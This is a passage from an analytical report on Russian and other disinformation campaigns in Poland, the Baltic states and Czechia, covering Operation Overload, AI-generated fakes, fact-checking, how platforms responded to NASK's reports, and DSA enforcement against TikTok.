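Operation Overload tries to use up newsrooms' time. Its operators make fake videos and screenshots, often with the stolen logo of a real news outlet, then email fact-checkers and journalists, or reply to or tag them on social media, asking them to verify the material. *Operation Overload* (2024), a report by the Finnish software company CheckFirst with the non-profit Reset Tech, counted more than 800 targeted organisations. Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026), an analysis for the German research centre CeMAS, dates the campaign to September 2023 at the latest and describes suspected links to the Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelganger.

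AI tools have multiplied the output of one pro-Russia disinformation campaign. According to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a repost of a Wired article, researchers found 230 separate items in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months from September 2024, a rise from about 19 a month to 73. The operators made most of the newer items with AI, largely with free consumer tools.

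The emails are a nuisance that a newsroom can live with once it knows what they are. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* of June 2025, the third report in the series, recorded over 700 emails, and RSN gives an upper estimate of 170,000 sent to more than 240 recipients. That estimate is roughly what results if every recorded email went to every address, and it works out at about three emails a day per recipient.

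Fact-checkers in south-east Europe quickly learned to ignore bogus verification requests. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, a journalist at the Croatian site Faktograf recalls that the first few emails looked like genuine enquiries. A colleague in Montenegro complained of wasted minutes. The newsrooms began ignoring the messages after they compared notes and recognised the repetitive English and lists of links. Better models could remove some of these giveaways, for example by writing to a Tallinn newsroom in good Estonian. It would be harder to disguise the request, which comes from a stranger who attaches several links to the same improbable video.

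Recognising the campaign also spares fact-checkers from checking every new claim. Between 30 June and 28 August 2026, CeMAS documented 141 Overload videos about elections in Germany, which falsely accused 53 politicians of anything from murder to addiction. Checking each accusation separately would have kept a newsroom busy for weeks. A newsroom that uses behavioural evidence, here the stolen logos and the accounts that post the videos, to identify them as Overload's can answer them all with one article about the campaign.

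Debunking fakes one by one can help the operators, because a debunk has to repeat the claim. If a fake has circulated only among bots, the fact-checker's article introduces it to its first human readers, on a site they trust. RSN notes that even an image stamped FAKE serves the campaign. CheckFirst therefore asks journalists not to report isolated fakes without explaining the operation behind them.

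In *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), ISD, a London-based research group, recommends covering Operation Overload only when a fake gains notable organic engagement, when the tactics change, or when large datasets reveal patterns that could help people detect it. For the second quarter of 2025, ISD found that platforms had removed most of the posts in its sample and that the rest had no notable organic engagement.

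Poland provides the best figures on reach in the region. ISD's *Russia-aligned campaigns amplify negative sentiment towards Ukrainians in Poland* (2025) followed seven posts on X between 22 April and 14 May 2025, just before the first round of the presidential election. The posts claimed that Ukrainian refugees were planning attacks on election day, and several used AI-generated narration over footage of British or French police. Together they drew 654,100 views and 5,725 likes and shares, or less than one like or share per hundred views. ISD traced the engagement on Overload's posts largely to a network of amplifier accounts. At least five of the posts also appeared on Bluesky, where they received one like in total.

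New Geopolitics' *Polish Election Country Report (2025)* (2025), which drew on monitoring by 28 organisations, nevertheless lists Overload among the key operations against the vote. ISD's judgement that the operation made only minimal efforts in that election fits the engagement figures better. An operation's presence in an election is easy to document, especially when it emails its work to fact-checkers.

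However, ISD's threshold means corrections come late, after a fake has a genuine audience. The Latvian shooting video, which belongs to a different operation, shows that a fake can spread too far for silence to be sensible. It already had a mass audience when Euronews published its account. A workable compromise is to prepare the check early, share it with other newsrooms, and publish only if the story reaches a wider audience.

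### How much of what they check is made with AI?

EDMO counts its members' fact-checks each month. In September 2026, 35 organisations in the EU and Norway published 1,525 fact-checking articles, of which 235 (15%) dealt with content created or manipulated with AI (EDMO, *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance*, 2026). The share was also 15% in June but lower in August, so it did not rise steadily over those months.

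The contributors include Demagog and Pravda in Poland, Demagog.cz, Re:Baltica, Delfi Estonia and 15min. However, EDMO reports only a combined figure, with no separate share for the Baltic states or Central Europe, where its regional hubs are BECID and CEDMO.

EDMO counts fact-checking articles, so a video debunked by six newsrooms counts six times, and a fake that no editor chose to check isn't counted. Machine-written text is mostly missing from this count, as it is from the EEAS's. Much of the AI content that is counted has little to do with influence operations. September's AI fakes included scenes of floods in Nepal and Tibet and a volcanic eruption in Indonesia, probably posted to earn money from views. They also included politically useful images of Ukrainians being dragged off to the front.

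News events also affect the figure. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, EDMO (2025) found AI-generated videos of a destroyed Ben Gurion airport. More synthetic pictures will appear in a month with a dramatic war and little footage than in a month of pension debates, regardless of changes in the technology.

ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI involved in 683 of 2,189 fact-checked claims worldwide between January and 21 April 2026, or 31%, about double EDMO's share. It samples claims from more countries, so it does not contradict EDMO, but citing one figure rather than the other can make AI look twice as important. Half of the fact-checkers in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey called deepfakes and synthetic media a major challenge, which is more concern than EDMO's share would suggest. The 15% of articles that involve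 AI may well take up much more than 15% of fact-checkers' time.

### Checking a suspicious voice or video

Regional training concentrates on where an item came from. BECID (2026) describes a workshop held on 30 March in which participants traced one suspicious image to the operation behind it. They ran a reverse-image search, looked up who had registered the website's domain, inspected the page's source code for traces it shared with other sites, and tracked which accounts had amplified the item. None of these steps requires judging whether a face looks real, so they would work equally well on a forged Euronews clip with a human narrator.

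For a recording of a politician, the equivalent work is to find the full speech, establish where the speaker was that day, and ask the speaker and anyone else who was present. One of Overload's videos about Poland opened with a genuine BBC report, then continued the journalist's narration with generated speech that insulted Ukrainian refugees. Software that gives the whole clip one score could easily rate it as genuine, but comparing it with the original broadcast shows where the generated speech begins.

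Detection software can provide useful hints, but it is not reliable enough to settle whether something is fake. Detectors do best on the generators and languages in their training data. ElevenLabs' tool recognised the company's own voices in Operation Undercut's videos, but that is little evidence of how it would perform on a rival's Lithuanian voice. Little evidence exists on how detectors perform in Polish, Czech, Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, and a newsroom in Riga cannot assume that an accuracy figure measured mainly on English applies to a Latvian phone recording. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 45% of organisations named the lack of reliable tools as a barrier to using AI.

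When most clips are genuine, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose a tool catches 90% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 10% of real ones, and that 150 of 1,000 suspicious clips are synthetic. It would flag 135 fakes and 85 genuine recordings, so nearly four in ten alarms would be false. For a newsroom, a false alarm is a serious error because it gives politicians an excuse to dismiss a genuine recording, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend".

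AI fakes are getting no easier to spot by eye. At the GlobalFact conference in Vilnius in June 2026, Adrianus Warmenhoven, a cybersecurity adviser for NordVPN, told fact-checkers he thought they were already undetectable. He may be right about the best fakes, but clumsy ones will keep circulating. The EU's diplomatic service found many of these in 2025. Delfi's fact-checkers in Estonia and Lithuania still teach teachers, parents and their own colleagues how to recognise AI fakes. The danger is that people taught this way come to trust anything without a visible flaw.

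### Do corrections change anything?

Corrections change beliefs, at least among people who read them. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in which fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and most of the gains were still measurable two weeks later. Cameron Martel and David Rand found in American experiments that warning labels cut belief in false headlines, and people's willingness to share them, by about a quarter, with smaller effects among those who distrusted fact-checkers. Indicator reported on an 18-month study that found fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement with false posts.

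These results come from elsewhere, and none tests a Russian campaign in a small language. They also cover only people who see the correction. The standing objection to fact-checking is that people who believed a false story seldom read the debunk, since those who look up fact-checks tend to be careful readers already.

Practitioners in the region largely accept this. Aistė Meidutė, who edits Delfi Lithuania's fact-checking section, said in April 2026 that fact-checking alone cannot neutralise false narratives and that its effect depends partly on reaching people beyond the usual news audience. BECID's *Quarterly Brief* (2026) likewise concludes that resilience takes "more than reactive fact-checking". University of Tartu students interviewed 54 employees of Estonian libraries and other memory institutions, who said people aged 30 to 50, especially men, were the hardest to reach. The employees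 described this group as short of time, sceptical and too sure of their own digital skills. The words "media literacy training" on a poster put people off, so one venue ran a workshop on optical illusions instead.

Disinformation may do some damage even if nobody believes a particular lie. Ieva Gajauskaitė, a senior official at the Lithuanian defence ministry, told the Vilnius conference that such attacks push people to question everything and so believe nothing. Frequent debunks of obscure fakes could encourage the same distrust, which is another reason for fact-checkers to be selective.

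A label on the post is the best way to get a fact-check to the people who see the false claim. Only platforms can attach these labels, so Meta's programme matters to fact-checkers for more than the money it pays them.

### Meta's programme

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays outside organisations to check posts. In January 2025 it announced the end of this programme in the United States, but it has kept it in the EU. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, Meta says its EU partners are certified by the International Fact-Checking Network or EFCSN. EFCSN (2025) describes its own membership as a prerequisite for European organisations.

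Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many contracts outside the United States to the end of 2026, so those contracts have less than a month to run. EFCSN's coordinator told Indicator that Meta had not announced, publicly or privately, an end to the programme outside the United States, and that he expected it to continue.

In Poland, Demagog and the local service of AFP, the French news agency, are partners in Meta's fact-checking programme, according to XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*. Meta would not comment on how long the agreements last, and Demagog would not discuss their details. Panizio and Canetta's *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU* draws on both Demagog.cz and the Polish Demagog to list falsehoods whose spread the programme had helped to limit. Both work for Facta, an Italian partner in the programme, so their enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat.

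The share of these newsrooms' income that comes from Meta is not public, and the worldwide figures are only a rough guide. In 2025 Meta supplied on average 34% of the revenue of organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, down from 46% in 2024. About 56% took part in its programme, and 38% of those received more than half their income from it. TikTok's programme fell from 12% to 5% of revenue over the same period, while American grants were also disappearing. Three-quarters of the organisations described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Fact-checkers inside larger companies, such as those at Delfi and 15min, have a parent company that could fund them for a while. A non-profit such as Demagog does not, so if the income stopped it would have to cut staff and check fewer new claims.

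Meta's likely alternative to professional fact-checking is Community Notes, which it began testing in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) reports that the notes may eventually replace it. Fact-checkers and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, would prefer to run the two together. Begeek also reports that only 3% of the content AFP had debunked received a note on Instagram. Notes would face a further difficulty in the Baltic states, because Meta publishes one only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. A language with a million speakers may not have enough active contributors to reach that agreement while a hoax is still spreading.

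## How much reported material do the platforms take down?

Platforms decide whether to show a fact-check label or suspend a fake account. Poland has the region's best record of how they respond when a public body asks them to act. In *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku*, Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues (2026) counted the responses to every report that NASK's Disinformation Analysis Centre sent in 2025. They work at the centre, so they have a stake in how the refusals look, but they publish enough detail for anyone to recalculate the figures. There seems to be no comparable count for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Czechia.

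### How a report reaches a platform

The centre's analysts found 37,016 of the 46,511 items by monitoring Polish-language social media. Members of the public, institutions and the security services sent in the other 9,495 through web forms and email. Analysts screen outside submissions first, and in 2025 they discarded about 7,000 of some 16,500 because the content broke neither a platform's rules nor the law. So when a platform rejects a report, it is disagreeing with an analyst who has already checked the item against the rules.

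Meta and TikTok have given the centre its own reporting tools. Meta's tool lets analysts follow a report's status and appeal against a refusal, but they cannot reopen the text they sent. TikTok's tool does not allow appeals. Google takes reports by email through a Polish contact, who passes them to the moderators. X asks analysts to report a post as any user would before they write to its contact point, and the ordinary menu has no category for disinformation. In the third quarter of 2025, X also gave the centre access to a form for legal requests. When analysts use it, X notifies the account holder, even if the account has a history of spreading disinformation. The centre has no contact at LinkedIn, Discord, Telegram or Bluesky, so it fills in the same public forms as everyone else. All 48 of its reports to those four platforms failed.

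"Moderated" covers the widest range of responses among the centre's three outcomes (removed, moderated and rejected). On X it mostly means that the platform suspended an account, so its posts were no longer visible. On Facebook it can mean that Meta deleted one fraudulent advert but left the advertiser free to publish another.

### The totals, with and without X

In 2025 platforms removed 5,572 of the reported items (12%), moderated 31,638 (68%) and rejected 9,301 (20%). On these figures they acted on four out of five reports, but one platform took most of those actions.

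| Platform | Reports | Removed | Moderated | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 33,834 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| Facebook | 8,515 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| TikTok | 1,768 | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| Google (YouTube and Google Ads) | 1,624 | 9% | under 1% | 91% |
| Instagram | 379 | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Threads | 222 | 9% | 0% | 91% |
| All platforms | 46,511 | 12% | 68% | 20% |
| All platforms except X | 12,677 | 39% | 7% | 54% |

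X received 73% of the reports. Most concerned bot accounts, many belonging to Operation Overload, which floods fact-checkers with forgeries, or to Undercut, a video campaign against aid to Ukraine. X suspended the accounts, and the centre recorded this as moderation. The other platforms received 12,677 reports. They removed the material in 4,910 cases, moderated it in 907 and rejected 6,860 reports, more than half.

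The fall in rejections over the year is also less than half as large without X. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues highlight the overall drop, from 61% in the first quarter to 16% in the fourth. On the other platforms the share fell from 63% to 45%. That is still an improvement, but some of it may come from changes in what the centre reported.

X's rejection rate varied greatly depending on who found the material. The centre's monitoring found 32,246 items, most of them bots, and X rejected about 3% of them. It rejected 84% of the 1,588 items that came from the public and other institutions. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues think bots are easier to identify than disinformation, which often takes knowledge of the language and context to recognise. They note that X's moderation team had one person fluent in Polish, according to its October 2025 transparency report.

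The removal rates of 70% for TikTok, 40% for Facebook and 9% for Google differ partly because the centre reported different material to each. Many of its YouTube reports concerned self-styled clairvoyants who predicted war, or videos about a flat Earth, whose makers label them as entertainment so that YouTube will leave them alone. Comparing how the platforms treated the same material is fairer. In January 2025 sellers advertised a forged version of mObywatel, the Polish state's digital identity app, on several platforms at once. TikTok removed 93 of the 105 items the centre reported, Instagram 9 of 13 and Discord none of 13. At the end of the year TikTok blocked all six accounts resembling Prawilne Polki that the centre had found there, while X and Facebook left theirs up. TikTok does seem to be stricter, and its removal rate would still be 69% without the 105 reports about the forged app.

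Removals do not always last. In August 2025 a TikTok account called "Polak na Donbasie" (a Pole in the Donbas) claimed to belong to a Polish volunteer in the Russian army and urged other Poles to enlist. TikTok blocked it soon after the centre reported it. The account came back at least twice, and the centre had to report it each time.

### What the percentages leave out

The centre's reports are not a random sample of Polish disinformation. Analysts can report thousands of items from one bot network, so a single operator can shift the national average. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues say that Overload and Undercut became more active in the second half of the year, yet the number of X reports peaked in the second quarter, when Poland was electing a president. The counts probably depend on what analysts pay attention to as well as on how active the operators are.

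The collection also includes investment scams, fake cancer cures and pages imitating a lottery, with no sign that a foreign government was involved. The published figures do not separate state-backed material from the rest, so they cannot show what share of Russian content stays online.

The removal figures do not include response times because the platforms do not disclose them. A post TikTok deleted within an hour and one it deleted twelve days later, when nobody was still reading it, both count as removed. Meta allows itself 48 hours to consider a report sent through its tool, a long time during a security crisis.

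The printed summary of the year also swaps two figures for the centre's own finds in the fourth quarter, giving 256 removed and 303 rejected. The chapter on that quarter gives 303 removed and 256 rejected, and only the chapter's figures add up to the quarter's totals of 976 removals and 1,199 rejections.

### Which reports succeed?

The centre sorts its reports by type of violation. In the second quarter it added a category for possible breaches of election silence, Poland's ban on campaigning immediately before and during a vote. The table gives totals for the four quarters.

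| Type of report | Reports | Removed | Moderated | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of a person or institution | 3,573 | 62% | 6% | 31% |
| False information | 1,362 | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| Manipulation, including posts by bots | 38,920 | 7% | 80% | 13% |
| Possible breach of election silence | 2,656 | 10% | 4% | 86% |

Platforms reject a low share of manipulation reports overall because many of the reports concern bot networks. Platforms rejected 83% of the 4,117 manipulation reports that came from outside the centre, which involved far fewer bots.

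Reporting has succeeded most clearly against impersonation. In the fourth quarter platforms removed 75% of the reported impersonation accounts but 13% of the reported false claims, though they moderated another 35% of the claims. A moderator can settle an impersonation case by checking whether the ministry runs the account, without taking a view on politics. Still, TikTok blocked one profile posing as Prime Minister Donald Tusk and kept another, and Facebook did the same with two pages imitating the lottery game Mini Lotto. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues could not find out why.

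Platforms acted least often on reports of false claims about the presidential election. In the first quarter the centre submitted 168 election-related reports and platforms acted on 12, including four of the 108 about plain falsehoods. During the first round of voting, a post on X falsely claimed that people could vote at several polling stations by photocopying the certificate that lets them vote away from home. Anyone could have checked the claim, but X did nothing when the centre reported it. In the second quarter platforms acted on 24% of 3,812 election reports, most of them about election silence.

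Better evidence doesn't seem to make the platforms much more likely to remove posts. In May 2025, after a man killed a porter at the University of Warsaw, posts claimed that the killer was Ukrainian. The centre reported the posts with statements from the police and prosecutors that he was Polish, but the platforms left them up. In December, after the killing of an 11-year-old girl in Jelenia Góra, Facebook blocked some posts that falsely blamed a Ukrainian but left up others that made the same claim.

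Platforms may have had grounds for many of these refusals. Most false statements are legal, and Meta's rules have no violation called disinformation. The centre judges for itself what breaks the rules, and it is part of a state institute funded by a government ministry. A platform that granted its every request would give a government considerable power over political speech.

Appeals Centre Europe, which has no connection to the Polish state, offers a partial check on the platforms' judgement. It rules on disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, but its decisions do not bind the platforms, which only have to engage in good faith (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). According to Euronews (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It reviewed 1,400 cases in which a platform had kept content that users had reported as hate speech, and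 overturned the platform's decision in 70% of them.

That suggests platforms often fail to apply their own rules, and not only when the complaint comes from NASK. But the cases come from across the EU, people tend to appeal when they feel sure they are right, and hate speech breaks platform rules far more clearly than a false claim about a candidate. Appeals Centre Europe's Polish-language *Raport dotyczący przejrzystości* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube as the platforms it covers, but not X.

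### The night of the drones

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, drones from Russia entered Polish airspace, and many false claims about the incursion appeared on Polish social media. The centre reported several kinds of post at once, so the episode is a useful test of which kinds platforms will act on in an emergency.

Some posts announced that war had begun in Poland. Others used photographs taken on other occasions to show Polish troops supposedly moving to the Belarusian border. The centre sent X proof that the photographs were unrelated. X kept the posts and added a note that the pictures appeared "without context", which does not make clear that the post is false. One of the most popular claims was that Ukraine had staged the incursion to drag Poland into the war, and platforms mostly took no action on it.

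The centre asked Meta's contact point to treat its reports as urgent. Meta considered them and rejected most, but said it had reduced the visibility of the posts. If it did, the "rejected" figures overstate its inaction, but nobody outside Meta, including the centre, can check.

The centre's quickest success was against a TikTok deepfake of Natalia Panczenko, an activist whose words anti-Ukrainian accounts had often distorted before. It showed her swearing at Poles who blamed Ukraine for the drones and warning that Russia would destroy Poland. TikTok removed it soon after the report. Another deepfake showed the Russian reporter Nikolai Dolgachev denying in Polish that Russia was responsible. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues write that TikTok removed it and that Facebook and Instagram labelled it false, but they caption a screenshot of one TikTok copy as a rejected report.

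Bot networks also spread the stories on X and Facebook. X deleted some of the accounts. Facebook labelled a few posts as false information and left the accounts active.

The deepfakes were easier to deal with than the written claims because each showed a real person saying something they had not said. Even without a language model, anyone can write a post blaming Ukraine, and to remove it, a moderator has to judge a disputed event before the investigation is finished.

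Much of the disinformation that followed the sabotage of the railway between Warsaw and Lublin on 16 November also stayed online. The authorities blamed two Ukrainian citizens who they said had worked with Russian intelligence, so moderators had to separate the true detail that the suspects were Ukrainian from the false conclusion that Ukraine was behind the attack. Some posts cited supposed "AI analyses" of photographs as proof that there had been no explosion.

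Platforms less often removed reported deepfakes that had no clear victim or that appeared in a political campaign. During the presidential campaign, X refused to remove deepfakes of the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski. Its rules forbid misleading synthetic media but allow it to do nothing if it cannot reliably establish that an item is misleading. Platforms also left up AI-generated pictures of invented voters that made a particular social group appear to support a candidate.

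### AI-made channels and short-lived adverts on YouTube

In September 2025 the centre reported a group of YouTube channels that published AI-generated videos in bulk. Most told sensational stories about Polish and world politics, and some dealt with history. The events were largely invented. Google blocked some of the channels after the centre wrote to its contact point, but many stayed up and similar new ones kept appearing.

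Flagging works poorly against this kind of output. The videos may not impersonate anyone, and a moderator has to watch a video and know the politics to judge it false. On its reporting form for ordinary users, YouTube asks for the exact moment of a violation and accepts one incident at a time.

Kaczmarczyk and colleagues suspect that many of the channels belong to organised networks, because they publish so often and regularly. If so, Google could act on the upload pattern and the links between accounts without judging the stories. But a regular schedule is weak evidence of a political operation, since someone seeking advertising revenue would also publish every day. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues also propose a system that automatically labels or blocks AI material, but blocking videos only because they contain it would remove many harmless ones.

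Adverts are also difficult to report. In the fourth quarter people sent the centre screenshots of YouTube adverts in which a deepfake of President Karol Nawrocki promoted a "national income support programme". The adverts ran before other videos, so viewers had no link to report and sent the address of the video they were watching instead. Analysts eventually obtained a direct link to one advert, and YouTube removed that advert. Google's public advert library lists adverts 48 to 72 hours late, so a two-day campaign can end before anyone is able to report it.

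The centre had no success against adverts that a government bought openly. In July and August 2025 the Israeli government's advertising agency ran Polish-language adverts that denied there was famine in Gaza, and the first of them blamed the UN for blocking aid. YouTube and Google's advertising network showed them about 28 million times. Google found no breach of its rules and only changed the adverts' category, from ones such as "Arts & Entertainment" to "Law & Government". Its stricter rules for political adverts did not apply, because they cover only election advertising. The advertiser used its own name, so there was no hidden network for Google to act against.

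### What the platforms report about themselves

Platforms also take down networks they find themselves, usually for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and several publish the results. The published numbers for the five countries are very small.

According to Odessa Journal's *Meta has uncovered a Belarusian influence operation in Poland*, Meta's threat report for the second and third quarters of 2025 described a network that originated in Belarus and targeted Polish users. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts, 12 Facebook Pages and 21 Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed one or more of the Pages, so either Meta caught the network early or it would never have attracted many followers.

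Google publishes a quarterly list of the campaigns it has stopped. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* highlights 12 channels linked to Poland, which Google closed in July for content that supported Russia and criticised the governments of Moldova and Ukraine. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists one domain that Google blocked from its news services over a Czech-language campaign linked to Czechia.

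These lists are a poor guide to what reaches people in the region, because Google sorts campaigns by the country they are linked to and the language they use. A campaign linked to Poland did not necessarily have a Polish audience. The problem is greater for the Baltic states. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) for the third quarter lists 382 channels linked to a Russian consulting firm that published in Russian against Ukraine and the West. Russian speakers in Narva or Daugavpils could watch those channels as easily as anyone in Russia, but a count of operations against Estonia or Latvia would not include them.

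TikTok publishes more detail on covert operations than its rivals, according to NATO StratCom COE, the alliance's strategic communications centre in Riga. It was also the only platform that responded directly when the centre tested how easy it is to buy fake engagement. The researchers paid for inauthentic comments on adverts. After 72 hours, 340% of the expected number had arrived on Instagram, about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube and none on TikTok. Facebook was also fairly resistant.

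The test measures what platforms stop when nobody reports it, which NASK's data cannot measure. X looks weaker on this test than its prompt response to the centre's bot reports suggests. Its suspensions in Poland seem to depend on someone outside the company finding the networks first.

X is also missing from the main scheme for comparing platforms, in which signatories of the EU's disinformation code report on their work every six months. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* gives the European Commission's list of the services covered, which includes those of Google and Meta as well as TikTok, LinkedIn and Bing, but not X.

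### Live speech on TikTok

TikTok looks like the strictest platform in both NASK's data and the Riga centre's test, but neither covers live broadcasts. From 18 October 2025 to 13 February 2026, CEE Digital Democracy Watch, a Warsaw think tank, followed 114 Polish-language accounts that used TikTok LIVE. TikTok removed three of them in that time (VSquare, 2026).

The hosts usually invited other accounts to join them, so three to ten people talked at once in a grid that looked like a television debate. Guests came and went, and a stream could run for hours. Participants called for Ukrainians to be deported and for Poland to leave the EU, and some openly incited violence against Ukrainians. Several accounts with apparent pro-Russian sympathies displayed the French flag, which has the same three colours as the Russian one and attracts less attention from moderators. TikTok recommended some streams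 to users who did not follow the hosts, and in several cases sent them notifications.

The figure of three removals out of 114 is not directly comparable with the 70% in NASK's data, because the researchers observed accounts they had chosen, while NASK counted what happened to items it had reported. The researchers describe several overlapping clusters rather than a single directed operation. Many of the clusters are tied to the movement around the far-right politician Grzegorz Braun, and some of the speech, however unpleasant, is ordinary domestic politics. But the study does show how little the usual tools achieve against live streams. Moderators cannot review a stream before it goes out, and outside researchers cannot consult it afterwards because TikTok gives them no archive. To report a remark, an analyst would have to be watching when someone made it.

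Behaviour-based detection does not help much either, because the streamers are real people who run their own accounts and earn money from their viewers. Some collect TikTok's virtual gifts, and others show on-screen codes for BLIK, a Polish mobile payment system. That leaves human moderators who understand the language. TikTok's transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 144 for Poland, 11 for Latvia, 10 for Estonia and 5 for Lithuania. The researchers want TikTok to suspend live streaming in the EU until it can moderate and archive the broadcasts.

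## Has the Digital Services Act made platforms act?

The researchers who followed TikTok's Polish live streams could only urge the company to suspend the streams. The European Commission can make a very large online platform (VLOP) change how its service works, and fine it if it refuses. But the Commission acts slowly, and a two-week campaign is over long before it reaches a decision.

### From an information request to a fine

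The Commission usually starts with a *request for information*, a list of written questions with a deadline. It may add a *retention order*, which requires the platform to keep documents and data it might otherwise delete. Neither step means the Commission has found anything wrong.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens *formal proceedings*. It can then order *interim measures* if it has initial evidence of a breach and users face an urgent risk of serious harm. Once it believes it can prove the breach, it sends the platform *preliminary findings*, and the platform can inspect the file and reply. Some cases end with *commitments*, which are changes the platform offers and the Commission makes binding. Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine, which the platform can challenge at the EU's General Court. The act sets no deadline for closing a case.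 *Poland's DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules* (Seavon, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that commitments are always the preferred outcome.

The Commission can take the first steps under the Act quickly. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, until then a fringe nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after his videos spread widely on TikTok. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) describes what followed. The Commission sent TikTok a request for information on 29 November and an order to retain data on 5 December. Romania's constitutional court annulled the vote on 6 December, relying partly on intelligence reports of a Russian operation, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December.

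After that the case slowed down. In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting facts, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its response "unacceptably slow", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Nine months later Regnier said the Commission was still asking TikTok for large amounts of information and evidence, and that other European elections might supply more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

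The three steps the Commission took within a month of the vote were all ways of gathering or preserving evidence. None required TikTok to change what its users saw.

### Risk duties and election guidelines

The Romanian case is based on Article 34 of the DSA, which requires VLOPs to assess systemic risks, and Article 35, which requires them to reduce those risks. A VLOP must assess the risks every year and before launching a feature that is likely to affect them critically. To reduce them, it might, for example, change its recommendation system, its moderation or its advertising rules, or label deepfakes.

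The national coordinators and the Commission published their first joint report on these risks in November 2025. According to Pingen's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), they named foreign information manipulation and disinformation among the recurring threats to elections and public debate. They also stressed that systemic risk lies in a platform's design and large-scale effects, not in individual pieces of content.

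This makes it much harder to punish a platform over a particular campaign. The Commission would have to show that the platform had overlooked that kind of campaign in its assessment, or that its precautions were unreasonable, and a single campaign is only one piece of evidence for either.

The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend, as reasonable precautions, election teams with knowledge of the local language, measures to slow the spread of false content, labels for AI-generated material, contact with national authorities and a review after the vote. Platforms should have these in place one to six months before an election and keep them for at least a month afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that does not follow them has to show that its own measures are equally effective.

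National coordinators also bring platforms together for round tables and stress tests, in which the companies rehearse their response to an imagined incident. Romania's coordinator held both in March 2025, before the repeat election in May. Also in March, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, spoke of a round table for Poland's presidential election. Two Polish members of the European Parliament asked who would attend, whether it would be public and who had set the criteria for judging campaign content (Bocheński and Zalewska (2025), in *'Round table' on elections in Poland*).

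The preparations for the Polish vote had some effect. X assigned a third contact person to NASK's Disinformation Analysis Centre, with sole responsibility for election disinformation. Platform representatives also promised to moderate false claims about how to vote, which are the easiest to check. But Kaczmarczyk and colleagues found that the platforms had no clear position on other election falsehoods, such as the popular claim that the EU was preparing a "Romanian variant", meaning it would interfere in the Polish result. Meta left those posts up, although the claim could make voters reject the result.

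### Prawilne Polki

The most useful Polish test of the act began seven months after that election. A TikTok account opened in May 2023 had posted entertainment videos in English. On 13 December 2025 it changed its name to "Prawilne_Polki", roughly "proper Polish women", with a profile text that rejected the EU and included the hashtag #polexit. Its posts in the new style that day were two videos of AI-generated women and a graphic with a question about which right-wing party viewers preferred.

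The account kept the followers it had gained under its old name. According to Polskie Radio, its earlier videos also remained visible, and each new video showed a different woman. One of them wanted "Polexit", Poland's departure from the EU, even if life became more expensive. She could not remember the country before it joined, but felt it had been more Polish then.

Radek Karbowski, a web developer, estimated that the account drew 200,000 impressions and nearly 20,000 likes in two weeks, Galka Reczko reports in *AI-generated videos showing young and attractive women promote Poland's EU exit*. That is a small audience for a country of Poland's size, but the account got about one like for every ten impressions. Operation Overload's posts before the presidential election got fewer than one like or share per hundred views. Some of the account's likes may have been fake, and nobody outside TikTok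 can tell how many.

The videos were not well made. Aleksandra Wójtowicz, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, pointed to unclear facial expressions and unnatural phrasing. She also said her research interviews had shown that some viewers do not notice such flaws.

Res Futura, a Polish group that analyses online information, posted examples on 28 December, and the fact-checkers at Konkret24 traced the account's history. Users and organisations reported the account, and TikTok deleted it around the end of the month. When Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, reported the government's reaction, it said the account was already gone.

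Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital affairs minister, had written to Virkkunen on the evening of 29 December. In Standerski (2025), *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform*, he made four requests:

1. The Commission should investigate TikTok for suspected breaches of its duties on systemic risk and moderation.
2. It should make TikTok report on the scale and reach of the videos and on what it had done about them.
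3. It should consider interim measures to limit the spread of AI-generated content calling for Poland to leave the EU.
4. It should coordinate with UKE, the Polish communications regulator, and tell the national authorities the outcome.

He argued that TikTok lacked adequate means of moderating AI-generated content and of showing users where it came from.

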